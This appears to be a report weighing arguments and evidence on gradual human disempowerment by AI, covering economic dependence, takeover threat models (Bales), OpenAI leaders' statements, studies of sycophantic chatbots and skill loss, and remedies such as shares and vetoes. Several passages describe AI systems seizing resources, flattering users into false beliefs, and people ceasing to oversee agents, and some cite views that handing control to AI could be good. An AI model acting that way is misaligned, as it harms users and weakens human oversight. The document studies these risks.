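Kulveit and colleagues argue that when governments protect people from an economy that no longer needs them, the danger can move elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they depend on the state for it, and the state no longer depends on them for taxes. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, and so win laws and public attitudes that favour more automation.

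The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay prosperous or get richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws that no person could properly check. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

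People with a small share of a much larger economy could still be richer than before. If output grew ten-thousandfold and people's share fell from all of it to 0.1%, they would have ten times as much. But this holds only for goods the economy can make more of. AI operations would also need land, energy and raw materials, and people with 0.1% of the spending power could easily be outbid for them. Kulveit and colleagues think that this is one way a comfortable population could become destitute and that the process could even end in human extinction. They add that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping it.

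Their case rests mostly on reasoning about incentives. For states, their main real example is the rentier state.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine built a fuller argument on the same example in 2025. They say that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. Labour-replacing AI removes the first reason. A software company pays high salaries and provides free meals because it might otherwise lose its programmers to a competitor, and it would stop if it no longer needed them. Parents may always prefer a human teacher, but a state that earns its money from AI gains no revenue by paying for the school.

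Drago and Laine call this the *intelligence curse*, after the "resource curse" that leaves many people poor in countries rich in oil or minerals. They expect the intelligence curse to be worse, because oil runs out and someone has to pump it, while AI keeps improving and could eventually do the physical work too. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

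The Gulf record fits only part of this argument. If governments invested only in people who earned them money, Gulf rulers would have had little reason to provide free schools and hospitals for half a century. Drago and Laine acknowledge such cases and cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality rate fell only from 263 to 109, and most of its people stayed very poor.

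Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear, arguing that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt and otherwise keep the money. Gulf rulers' pay rises during the Arab uprisings fit this explanation. So people can be well provided for without being economically useful, but it seems to help if their rulers are afraid of them. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken this second protection as well, since surveillance could expose a revolt early and armed drones could crush it. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, and cite Norway as a country that did.

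Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) overstate the analogy in *Position*, a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models. They name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and say that most of their citizens live in "abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are the best evidence that a state can provide well for citizens whose labour it doesn't need. The proposal doesn't depend on this mistake. A tax on AI use could replace some of the revenue that governments lose when wages shrink. But by the reasoning of Kulveit and colleagues, it would also make those governments more like rentier states, because they would rely on income from machines.

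### Millidge's case that little would change

In a November 2025 essay, Beren Millidge accepts that gradual disempowerment would be very bad for humanity as a single agent, but argues that almost every individual is already disempowered. If a woman with an ordinary job quit, for example, her employer would hire someone much like her. Nothing she buys changes a price. She may lose her job in a recession that she did not cause and can't explain, and her vote will almost certainly never decide an election. Algorithms choose much of what she watches. Nobody asked her whether she wanted smartphones, mass migration or AI, and her children may grow up to reject her beliefs.

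Yet people like her are reasonably happy. They enjoy their friends and work, and find meaning in their families and hobbies. Very few want to steer civilisation. Millidge asks why it should matter to her whether the distant officials, bankers and engineers who shape her life are human or AI. If the AIs were even moderately well disposed towards people, they might govern her better than the humans do.

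He also thinks people could live well on a tiny share of what an AI civilisation produced. Astronomers estimate that the observable universe contains between 200 billion and a trillion galaxies, so a billionth of them would be hundreds of galaxies, enough to support trillions of people in comfort. Rich societies today spend roughly 30% of their income on welfare and 0.1% on foreign aid, both far more than a billionth. AI systems might leave human property alone because it would be too small to be worth seizing, and because respecting property would help them deal with one another. Some might support people out of curiosity, respect for their origins, or a wish to show other AI systems that they were cooperative.

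Millidge considers this outcome uncertain. A single dominant AI would have no reason to give people anything unless its developers had made it care about them. Fierce competition among many AI systems could gradually eliminate whatever they had set aside for humans. He thinks very intelligent systems might be able to avoid such competition, partly because they could copy themselves exactly and so keep their values stable.

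His historical comparison is with aristocrats, whose descendants have lost most of their families' power but often still have money and fine houses, and no longer die of smallpox. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, had made the same comparison in a January 2025 comment on Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could even be good from an impartial ethical perspective.

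### What critics can answer

Millidge argues persuasively that one person has little influence, but people can have a lot of influence as a group. Dockers can close a port if they all stop work, even though an employer could replace any one of them. Shoppers together determine what factories make, although none of them can move a price alone. AI could therefore destroy most of this joint power without any one person noticing a change in their own influence.

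The woman's contentment may also depend on that joint power. Millidge points out that poor people in rich countries now get far better food, housing and healthcare than the poor did in the eighteenth century, and he describes this as essentially charity from a much richer society. But over those two centuries poor people also gained the vote and formed unions, which gave governments and employers a reason to share the wealth. If that pressure explains much of the generosity, an AI civilisation might be far richer than ours and still give people less.

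Millidge could reply that people rarely manage to use their joint power. He thinks nobody really controls events even today, and that governments and billionaires are mostly carried along by technology, markets and fashion. If so, humanity has less control to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. But dockers can win a pay rise without controlling history, and people can lose that kind of power even if nobody controls the course of events.

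Critics can also object that replacing human officials with AI ones could make rulers less dependent on the people they rule. Human rulers, however remote, need other people to pay taxes, run offices and carry guns, but AI rulers might not. If so, people would have to rely on the AI systems' values, or on the habits of cooperation that Millidge hopes for.

The aristocrats are a favourable example. Those who did well after losing power mostly lived in countries where courts continued to protect their property and they kept the same rights as everyone else. Russian nobles lost their estates after 1917, and many fled or died. Even the aristocrats who did well lost power to other humans, whose needs were much like their own.

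Millidge's argument is also mainly about influence over the wider world. The woman he describes still chooses her friends, raises her children and decides how to spend her evenings. Her happiness is some evidence that people can do without a political say, but it is little evidence of how she would fare if AI systems also managed her daily life, the kind of control Tocqueville feared more.

### Everyone, or everyone except a few?

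*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people in general will lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, accepts that wages may disappear but doubts that power will pass from humans to AI systems. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition from cheap copies could push their pay down to the cost of running a machine, and governments could tax anything left over. It is therefore more likely that a small number of people will own nearly everything.

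The essay also says it is hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose control if their AI systems told them the truth, since they would have plenty of warning and be few enough to make a deal. Its rough guess is that all humans losing power, with the technical problem of alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that a slow process would give people time to respond to problems as they appeared, with powerful AI to help them.

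Defenders of the original paper reply that people can keep formal power without having real control. British officials still collect taxes in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. The example is weaker than it looks, because English kings lost most of their power through civil war, an execution and a revolution, and later ones knew what might happen if they resisted. A better reply is that people who live entirely on investments would have nothing to fall back on if the state stopped protecting their property, whereas someone who loses her savings today can go on earning wages.

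For a person with no capital, the two sides describe similar futures. She would depend on a provider she can't influence, whether a group of billionaires or a network of machines. The billionaires might treat her better or worse than the machines would, but she could not enforce her claims on either.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares letting them decide when much better AI is available to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Kant used the same comparison to children to condemn paternal government. A defender of the essay could reply that aligned AI, unlike Kant's paternal ruler, would pursue what people themselves wanted. How well this answers Kant's objection depends on whether people could still overrule the AI.

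### What counts as disempowerment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) asks when AI systems gaining power would mean people losing it. He distinguishes three kinds of loss: *domination*, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; *incapacitation*, in which people can no longer build good daily lives; and *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. If AI systems cared for people well and left them to run their own homes, those people would escape incapacitation but not disenfranchisement.

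Bales argues that people don't necessarily lose power when AI gains it. One party's gain is another's loss when the power is over others, but not when it is the power to do things. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer, and her patients gain years in which to pursue their own plans. Most arguments that AI systems will seek power concern the power to do things, since money and technology are useful for almost any goal. These arguments therefore need further steps to show that people would lose power.

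One route is for AI systems to take control of people in order to use their labour or prevent their resistance. The systems would have to be in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to control people but not so strong that people could neither help nor threaten them. Force would also have to work better than trade, which often takes fewer resources and carries less risk than war. The other route is for AI systems to take the resources that people need. Bales thinks this is likely mainly if their goals have no natural limit. A system told to make as much money as possible, forever, might seek unlimited resources, while one told to assess a single share trade in the next minute would not.

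Bales considers the arguments for radical disempowerment speculative. But he is writing about AI systems that seize power, and he explicitly sets aside the combined effects of many systems with modest goals. Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned with those effects, so Bales's demanding conditions don't refute their argument.

Bales also describes a future close to Millidge's, in which people flourish and keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity has a say in almost nothing that happens. Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment, because he thinks the answer depends partly on whether such a future would be bad.

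*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of regaining it. People delegate decisions all the time without meeting these conditions. A population that let AI run everything but could still change the rules would resemble a patient who trusts her doctor and can find another one. To remain in that position, it would have to be able to take back control even after a century without practice.

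### What company leaders have said

Leaders of AI companies publicly rejected rule by AI in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. That month, Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should not train AI systems without a strong case that people would stay in control, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*. In early November he wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence". He also opposed a future in which people are left doing whatever tasks AI systems reward.

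On 18 November, Altman told the New York Times that giving control to AI would be a "terrible idea" and could happen by accident or by design (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed with him on this but not on all the risks and safeguards.

The two men set out a joint position on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and give this as a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want to preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future". The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than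 people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on such limits.

The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in his commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point about limits that can move, since a company under pressure could keep raising them. The demand for safeguards could constrain a developer, but only if someone else could judge the safeguards inadequate and stop the work.

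The statement also says that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Kulveit and colleagues see competition as a main reason people would lose control. Both could be right, because rivalry between ten companies may stop any one of them from dominating while pushing all ten to remove people from decisions. Even if people remain in control of the future, only a few hundred of them might have any say. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman has warned against this too, but keeping AI under human control would not by itself prevent it.

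### Which claim each position needs

The table sorts these positions by the claims they depend on. Some combine more than one.

| Position | Main claim | What would weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Durability, and also intrinsic, since they count lost control as an enormous loss even if living standards hold up | Providers that keep supporting people they neither need nor fear |
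| Drago and Laine | Durability | The same |
| Chan and colleagues | Psychological: meeting material needs without protecting agency is probably not enough for wellbeing | People who do well for decades under arrangements they did not choose |
| Altman and Brockman | Intrinsic, if they value human control for its own sake | Evidence that people object only to insecure or unkind rule |
| Millidge | Sufficiency, for influence over the wider world | Provision that fails once people lose their joint power |
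| *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* | Sufficiency, if AI is aligned | Aligned AI that serves its owners and neglects everyone else |

80,000 Hours falls between these camps. It grants that happy people in a society run by benevolent AI might have something like a utopia, and that humanity might one day choose to hand over the future. It worries about an unintended handover that few people would endorse. On this view, consent matters, but a generation that agreed to the arrangement could bind descendants who never had the choice.

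Few of the writers who fear gradual disempowerment predict that people who are well cared for would be miserable. Kulveit and colleagues could accept Millidge's account of a contented woman with no influence and still expect her great-grandchildren to go hungry. The disagreement is about whether that care would last, which surveys of happiness in the Gulf or in Swiss cantons can't settle. Evidence about which providers kept paying, and why, is much more relevant.

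## How far the historical evidence applies to an AI provider

Danish officials, Gulf monarchs and nursing home administrators all worked through human staff, and most of them depended on other people or feared them. An AI provider, whether it answered to a few owners or to nobody, might be far more capable than any of them and depend on people far less. These differences make the historical record too pessimistic a guide in some ways and too optimistic in others.

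| Feature | Most historical providers | An AI provider | The record is probably |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | Few officials, poor information | Could follow every person's case | Too gloomy |
| Respect for people's culture | Often contempt | Need not despise anyone | Too gloomy |
| A visibly freer group nearby | Nearly always | Perhaps none | Too gloomy about humiliation, too hopeful about rescue |
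| Motive | Profit, duty, reputation, staying in power | Depends on its training and its owners | Uncertain either way |
| Need for its dependants | Some | Little or none | Too hopeful |
| Chance of exit or revolt | Poor, but real | Probably worse | Too hopeful |
| Power to shape wants | Schools, sermons, propaganda | Daily private conversation with each person | Too hopeful |

Many providers did harm through incompetence. The Bureau of Indian Affairs lost track of what it owed, and Australian officials tried to feed children better by controlling Aboriginal families' welfare money. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners would always fail in this way, because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this argument because it can record local knowledge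 and process far more of it than any human office.

Their model compares a headquarters with local managers, such as those of a café chain. If a manager can't pass on what she knows about her neighbourhood, the chain does best when she owns her café, because she then gains more from learning what customers want. Once AI can transfer that knowledge, it is more efficient for headquarters to own the cafés if

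λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of her effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that she could produce alone. If she could produce half of it alone, coordination would have to multiply it by more than 2.5, but if she could produce only a tenth, 1.3 would be about enough. The model concerns output, so it doesn't show whether she is happier with less to decide.

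Colonizers' contempt explains some of the harm in colonial cases, but an AI system could teach in Greenlandic without considering Greenlanders backward. Isaiah Berlin would reply that deciding for people is itself a form of contempt, even when the provider is polite.

People also suffered from comparing themselves with others. Greenlanders worked beside Danes who earned more for the same job. By contrast, if AI provided for everyone, its owners might be the only visibly freer people. But freer outsiders also helped. A federal judge from outside Pennhurst ordered that its residents get care in the community. If one provider ran the whole world, no outside court could do this.

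An AI provider's motives could be better than those of any historical provider, or worse. Developers might train it to care about people for their own sake, which no colonial office reliably did. They might also try to do this and fail, or train it to serve its owners instead.

The historical record is too optimistic a guide here, because an AI provider would need people less than past providers did. Even an oil monarch needs clerks and soldiers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated economic power can concentrate political power and weaken the incentive to invest in people's skills.

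Even if AI made provision very cheap, the provider's motives could still matter. Equatorial Guinea's rulers could easily have afforded to save more children, and they didn't. Cost does matter to some extent, since part of Denmark's interest in Greenland's birth rate came from the cost of a growing population.

People with nothing to bargain with can sometimes leave or rebel, as the Guaraní did. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes Subramanyam Sahoo's argument that people will delegate more and more to AI because it is faster, lose their abilities as a result, and become less and less able to resist. An AI provider could also talk privately with each person every day, which no priest in the missions could do. If it could shape what people want, their contentment would be even weaker evidence that it treated them well.

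### What happens when people ask AI to decide

Research on today's chatbots is relevant to these last two worries. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models rate the conversations and summarise the patterns.

In the study's terms, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A chatbot might contribute to this by confirming her false belief that the neighbours are spying on her, pronouncing her boyfriend "toxic", or writing a break-up message that she sends word for word. On this definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values within it, and losing a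 skill isn't necessarily disempowering. The study therefore concerns the power to shape beliefs and wants, and provides little evidence about who governs whom.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

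These figures mostly count conversations that could mislead someone. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice. The ratings are also rough, since more than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a scale of only four levels.

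In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were much lower when users had acted against their values, often because they already regretted what they had done. A provider that relied on user ratings would therefore learn about some of its mistakes, but not about the false beliefs it had encouraged.

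Sharma and colleagues also tested a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over someone's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change how often this happened. A provider with generally good aims may therefore not protect people's agency unless its developers also train it to.

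Experiments confirm that people can like advice that changes them for the worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot became less willing to repair the conflict, but they trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close they found the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it had any information about them.

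Many people also act on what AI tells them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues randomly assigned 2,302 British adults to talk with a chatbot for twenty minutes about either a personal problem or hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and they were about as likely to do so when the stakes were high. But 60% of the hobby group said the same, so the counselling probably accounts for only about 16 of those percentage points. The counselling brought no lasting gain in wellbeing over the chat about hobbies.

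Longer use has produced worse results. Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. Participants became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than a comparison group, and ate dinner alone more often. Many of them would not have chosen to talk to AI so much, so the study is better evidence about prescribed use than about voluntary use.

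### Skill and felt control

If people lose the ability to manage without AI, they will find it harder to refuse what it offers. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had the assistant.

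That gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers dropped anyone who couldn't solve a few of the early problems, but weak solvers could pass by asking the AI. When a second experiment with 585 people tested ability beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who lose help may also do worse than people who never had it, as Schulz and Hanusa found when students stopped visiting nursing home residents. The second experiment partly addressed this by giving the comparison group a help panel and then removing it too.

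How people used the assistant seems to matter. Those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People with the assistant chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where later skill depended more on how much people had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

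Evidence from real jobs is thinner. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study of experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4%. But the study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who depended on AI said their critical thinking was fading and they had lost confidence in themselves, though these problems may be part of why they came to depend on it.

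Other users report the opposite. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Most felt more capable of shaping their own lives, which this report calls personal control. One woman credited AI with helping her to recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Few felt they had gained power over institutions, which this report calls a political say, and a German actor described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society.

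Beacock and colleagues studied only people who used AI daily, and anyone it made feel helpless would probably have stopped using it. They also warn that feeling capable may not bring lasting ability or power. How much the AI does may matter too. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) describes earlier research in which a little computer assistance supported people's sense of control, while a lot of assistance weakened it, even when it helped them reach their goals.

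### From one user to a whole society

All of these studies concern people whose society still works much as before. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to change jobs can ignore its answer, ask her sister or close the app. Her employer still needs workers and her government still needs taxpayers, however much she relies on AI. If everyone relied on AI and it also did the jobs, she would lose the protection of being needed, even if her own behaviour stayed the same. Studies of individual users could therefore miss this harm, however many were done.

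The evidence can also make AI look more harmful than it is. People who turn to AI for advice about their lives are often already in trouble, and some may be even worse off without it. Most experiments last days or weeks, so they can't show what people would learn to do with decades of free time and an excellent AI tutor.

Workers whose employers use software to assign and monitor their tasks are a closer comparison, because they usually didn't choose it. Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, found that some forms of this were associated with less autonomy and more intense work. The harm was almost entirely in central and eastern Europe, while results in western Europe were generally neutral. They attribute the difference to labour market institutions, such as those that give workers some power over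 how employers use the software. Other differences between the regions could explain the gap, but the finding is consistent with the view that the effects of being managed by software depend partly on whether people can challenge how it is used.

### Three futures with the same abundance

Suppose Ana, a thirty-year-old woman, has a comfortable home, excellent healthcare and more money than she needs, all produced by AI. In each of the three futures below, the system's managers want to demolish her neighbourhood to build a power station. The futures differ only in how control is distributed.

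In the first future, Ana chooses her friends, home and hobbies but has no political say, so she can't stop the demolition. Her position resembles that of a well-off Emirati, so she would probably rate her life highly and feel free. We can be fairly confident of this for a few decades. Mill's prediction that initiative and public spirit would decay over generations is much less certain, because nobody has tested it well. It is more doubtful whether her provider would keep supporting her, since Gulf rulers feared their citizens and Ana's provider may have no reason to fear her.

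In the second future, AI also decides where Ana lives, what she eats and how she spends her day. Before the demolition starts, it moves her into a home it has correctly predicted she will like. The experiments and the studies of institutions suggest that she would become less active and lose everyday skills. They support moderate confidence in the direction of this effect, but not its size, because few institutions were nearly as kind or competent as this AI. Whether she would be miserable is harder to predict. The yoked monkeys mostly did no worse than monkeys in standard cages, and someone who had never run her own life might say she was content. She would also be the least able to notice or resist if the care got worse.

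Few people ask for this today. According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), most adults want more control over how AI is used in their lives, and people rely on it less for subjective or personally important tasks. But Ana could still end up in the second future by delegating one small chore at a time.

In the third future, Ana and her neighbours can vote to stop the demolition, but none of them has a paid job. Evidence from retirees and Cherokee families suggests that most people can do well on unearned income. We can be fairly confident of this for people who have had careers, but less so for Ana, who might never have one. How well people do also depends heavily on whether everyone stops working at the same time. Chan and colleagues expect that if AI displaces only some people, norms about work will persist and hurt those without jobs.

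Free time might also make Ana's say count for more. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) argues that a shortage of citizens' time has always limited self-government, and that machines could end that shortage. But it adds that freed time goes wherever institutions direct it, so Ana might spend hers serving on committees or watching television. Her provision should be safer than in the other two futures, but only if the system has to obey the vote, since having a vote did not stop Nauruans from losing their savings.

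### Ways to keep some power

One response to the durability claim is to give people shares in the AI economy instead of a government income. A parliament can end that income in one budget, but taking away property usually requires new laws and invites lawsuits. Ownership does little to address the psychological claim, since a shareholder may have nothing to decide.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects human owners to keep their capital by default, but *Dos Capital* questions the assumption that they would keep it once machines do everything. Even Millidge, who thinks most people could live well without influence, argued in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that owning capital would not by default keep people in control of a competitive AI economy.

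People can also lose assets they own individually. From 1887 the US government divided much tribal land into individually owned plots. By 1934 tribal and individual Indian holdings had fallen from about 138 million acres to 48 million. The government sold what it classed as surplus, and many owners sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Shares would avoid some of these losses if people couldn't sell them, or if a community held them jointly, as the Eastern Cherokee hold their casino.

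In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), Irwin and colleagues argue that governments should pass a tax on AI use before they lose the incentive to serve citizens. Timing matters for ownership too, because people can bargain for shares more easily while the economy still needs their work.

Local self-government best fits the psychological claim. A town that runs its own school and clinic gives many residents real decisions to make, and evidence from American reservations and British Columbia suggests, but doesn't prove, that local control helps. Self-government does less for durability, because a town council that depends on the provider for money and electricity can't stop the provider from cutting its budget, even if the council decides how to spend it.

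A right to leave protects personal control, and it supports durability if providers compete for people or lose something when they go. Like a wife who wants to leave an unhappy marriage, Ana would need her own money and somewhere to go. If every provider used the same AI system under the same terms, moving to another provider would not free her from either. A right to leave also does little for people who are too ill or too attached to a place to go, and it does nothing to preserve the language left behind by those who do.

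Vetoes come closest to answering the intrinsic claim, at least in Pettit's version, because they limit the provider's power whatever its intentions. They also support durability if people can use them to block cuts. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies his idea of freedom to AI, using the example of a bank whose algorithm decides who gets a loan. Citizens need enough influence over the bank's officials to challenge the algorithm's decisions, and a complaints form the bank can ignore would leave them as dominated as before.

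*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that if AI became better than people at running welfare programmes or a central bank, insisting on human participation would mean running them less well. People could die if a human veto delayed a vaccine, so it makes sense to reserve vetoes for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as changes to who controls the system.

People may also stop using a veto they still have. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes users who gradually stopped supervising AI agents that had worked well for months. It would be safer to require an elected body's approval before the provider changes anyone's housing or income than to rely on a right to object, because the change would then be blocked if nobody paid attention. Members might still approve whatever an AI adviser recommended. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*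 (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice made people almost entirely unwilling to withhold judgement, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy partly reversed this, so an assembly might do better if it regularly planted errors in the AI's proposals and rewarded members who caught them.
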